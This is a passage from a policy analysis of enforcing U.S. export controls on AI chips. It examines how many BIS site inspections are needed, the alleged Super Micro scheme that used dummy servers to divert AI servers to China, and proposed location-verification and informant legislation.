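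The two-stage plan for a stock of a million chips needed 90 site visits a year, or about 6% of BIS's current total. So BIS may already have enough officers for a modest random program, but it would need a list of where the chips should be.

In May, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks. Quotas can encourage haste, as BIS says, but a number it derived from a violation threshold and a detection probability would not be arbitrary.

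### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a license. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro confirmed its connection with all three in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

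The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and that a shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. In the department's account, the $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, though news reports often give it as the value of the diverted servers. The department puts the value of the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 at $510 million or more.

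At $50,000 per chip, the price in the smuggling order that CNAS described, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips, enough to reach CNAS's violation threshold in about three weeks. The estimate is rough because prices differ between models and the servers contain other parts.

The group allegedly set out thousands of dummies, non-working replica servers, to hide the missing ones. Super Micro's own compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025, and prosecutors say dummies stood in a warehouse the buyer had rented. One of the company's auditors was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer and received photos and videos of the dummies from Sun, according to Scannell's (2026) account of the indictment, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*.

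Some of the same dummies allegedly appeared again when the Commerce Department inspected. Before that visit, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker moving serial-number labels onto the dummies and their boxes. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and reports that Sun was accused of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. The Justice Department calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say in its announcement whether the officer was fooled.

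If the allegations are true, the inspections lacked several conditions that a valid sample needs:

- The group had time to prepare the warehouse, so the notice was too long or somebody leaked the date.
- A label identified a server only as long as nobody moved it.
- One auditor relied on pictures from a person who was working for the other side.
- Senior people at the manufacturer were helping the buyer, so the company's audit was not independent.

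A better random draw would not have fixed any of this. Inspectors went to the right buyer, and if dummies had replaced all the real servers, any server they picked would have been a dummy. They needed a test that dummies would fail, such as switching on a few randomly chosen servers and requesting signed replies from their chips. That should have exposed the dummies, since they didn't work. Inspectors would first have had to connect the stored servers, so a buyer who keeps many expensive servers in boxes is a good candidate for a longer and more thorough check.

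The case also shows why it helps to have a list from someone other than the buyer. Super Micro knew how many servers it had sold, so the buyer couldn't simply declare fewer. That may be why the group needed so many dummy servers.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Chang had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Sun's plea makes the central claims more credible, but a court has yet to test the case against Liaw and Chang.

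Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that an Nvidia spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition" because the company doesn't service smuggled systems. Refusing service is probably a weak deterrent. One American supercomputing center recorded a failure rate of 0.45% a year, and at that rate a smuggler could run most of the chips for years without replacing them.

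### What has changed since

BIS has gained staff over the past decade, but only part of that growth was for inspections. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. More than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications technology from foreign threats, while the enforcement side grew from 171 positions to 247. About 9% of all BIS positions were vacant at the end of that period, and the bureau had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016. The Inspector General noted in May that Congress has since provided money specifically for more export control officers.

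Congress has also been working on the *Chip Security Act*, which would make exporters build location checks into advanced AI chips. As introduced in May 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require this for exported chips (TechRadar, *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip (MeriTalk, *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, the month of the Super Micro indictment (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

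By November, the Senate had put the proposal into its version of the yearly defense bill. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, House and Senate leaders agreed to include the proposal in the final text, people familiar with the talks told Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

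Location checks would give inspectors evidence of a chip's location that doesn't come from its owner, which they have lacked. In a case like Super Micro's, the dummies would never have responded to a location request, and the real chips might have responded from China. Inspectors would also have good reason to visit if a chip didn't respond for months. But the requirement would apply only to chips exported after it took effect, so it would largely not cover chips already abroad.

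The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," as quoted in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman. It is fair to call them untested, since Avellar and Grunewald, who favor timing a chip's replies, had not tested their ratings of such methods. The claim that they may be infeasible is harder to defend, because the text introduced in 2025 required only techniques that were feasible when the law took effect.

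The former congressman also fears that buyers will turn to Chinese chips, much as satellite makers redesigned their products to avoid American parts after Congress tightened export rules in 1998. If that happened, a registry of American chips would cover a shrinking share of the world's stock. He cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But American law already restricts chip sales to China, so those figures are weak evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react to a location check.

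A separate bill would pay informants, who can reveal sites that no list includes. The Senate has passed it, and the House has yet to vote, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Informants whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10% to 30% of the fines, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

The government has begun to regulate who uses chips abroad as well as where they are. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for some shipments to overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China. A data center may also need a license if it starts using chips it already has to serve such a company. Inspectors can't detect a violation by counting servers or checking their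 location, because every chip may be where the registry lists it. They would need to see the operator's customer records, or sample what the chips have been doing, as Shavit proposed.
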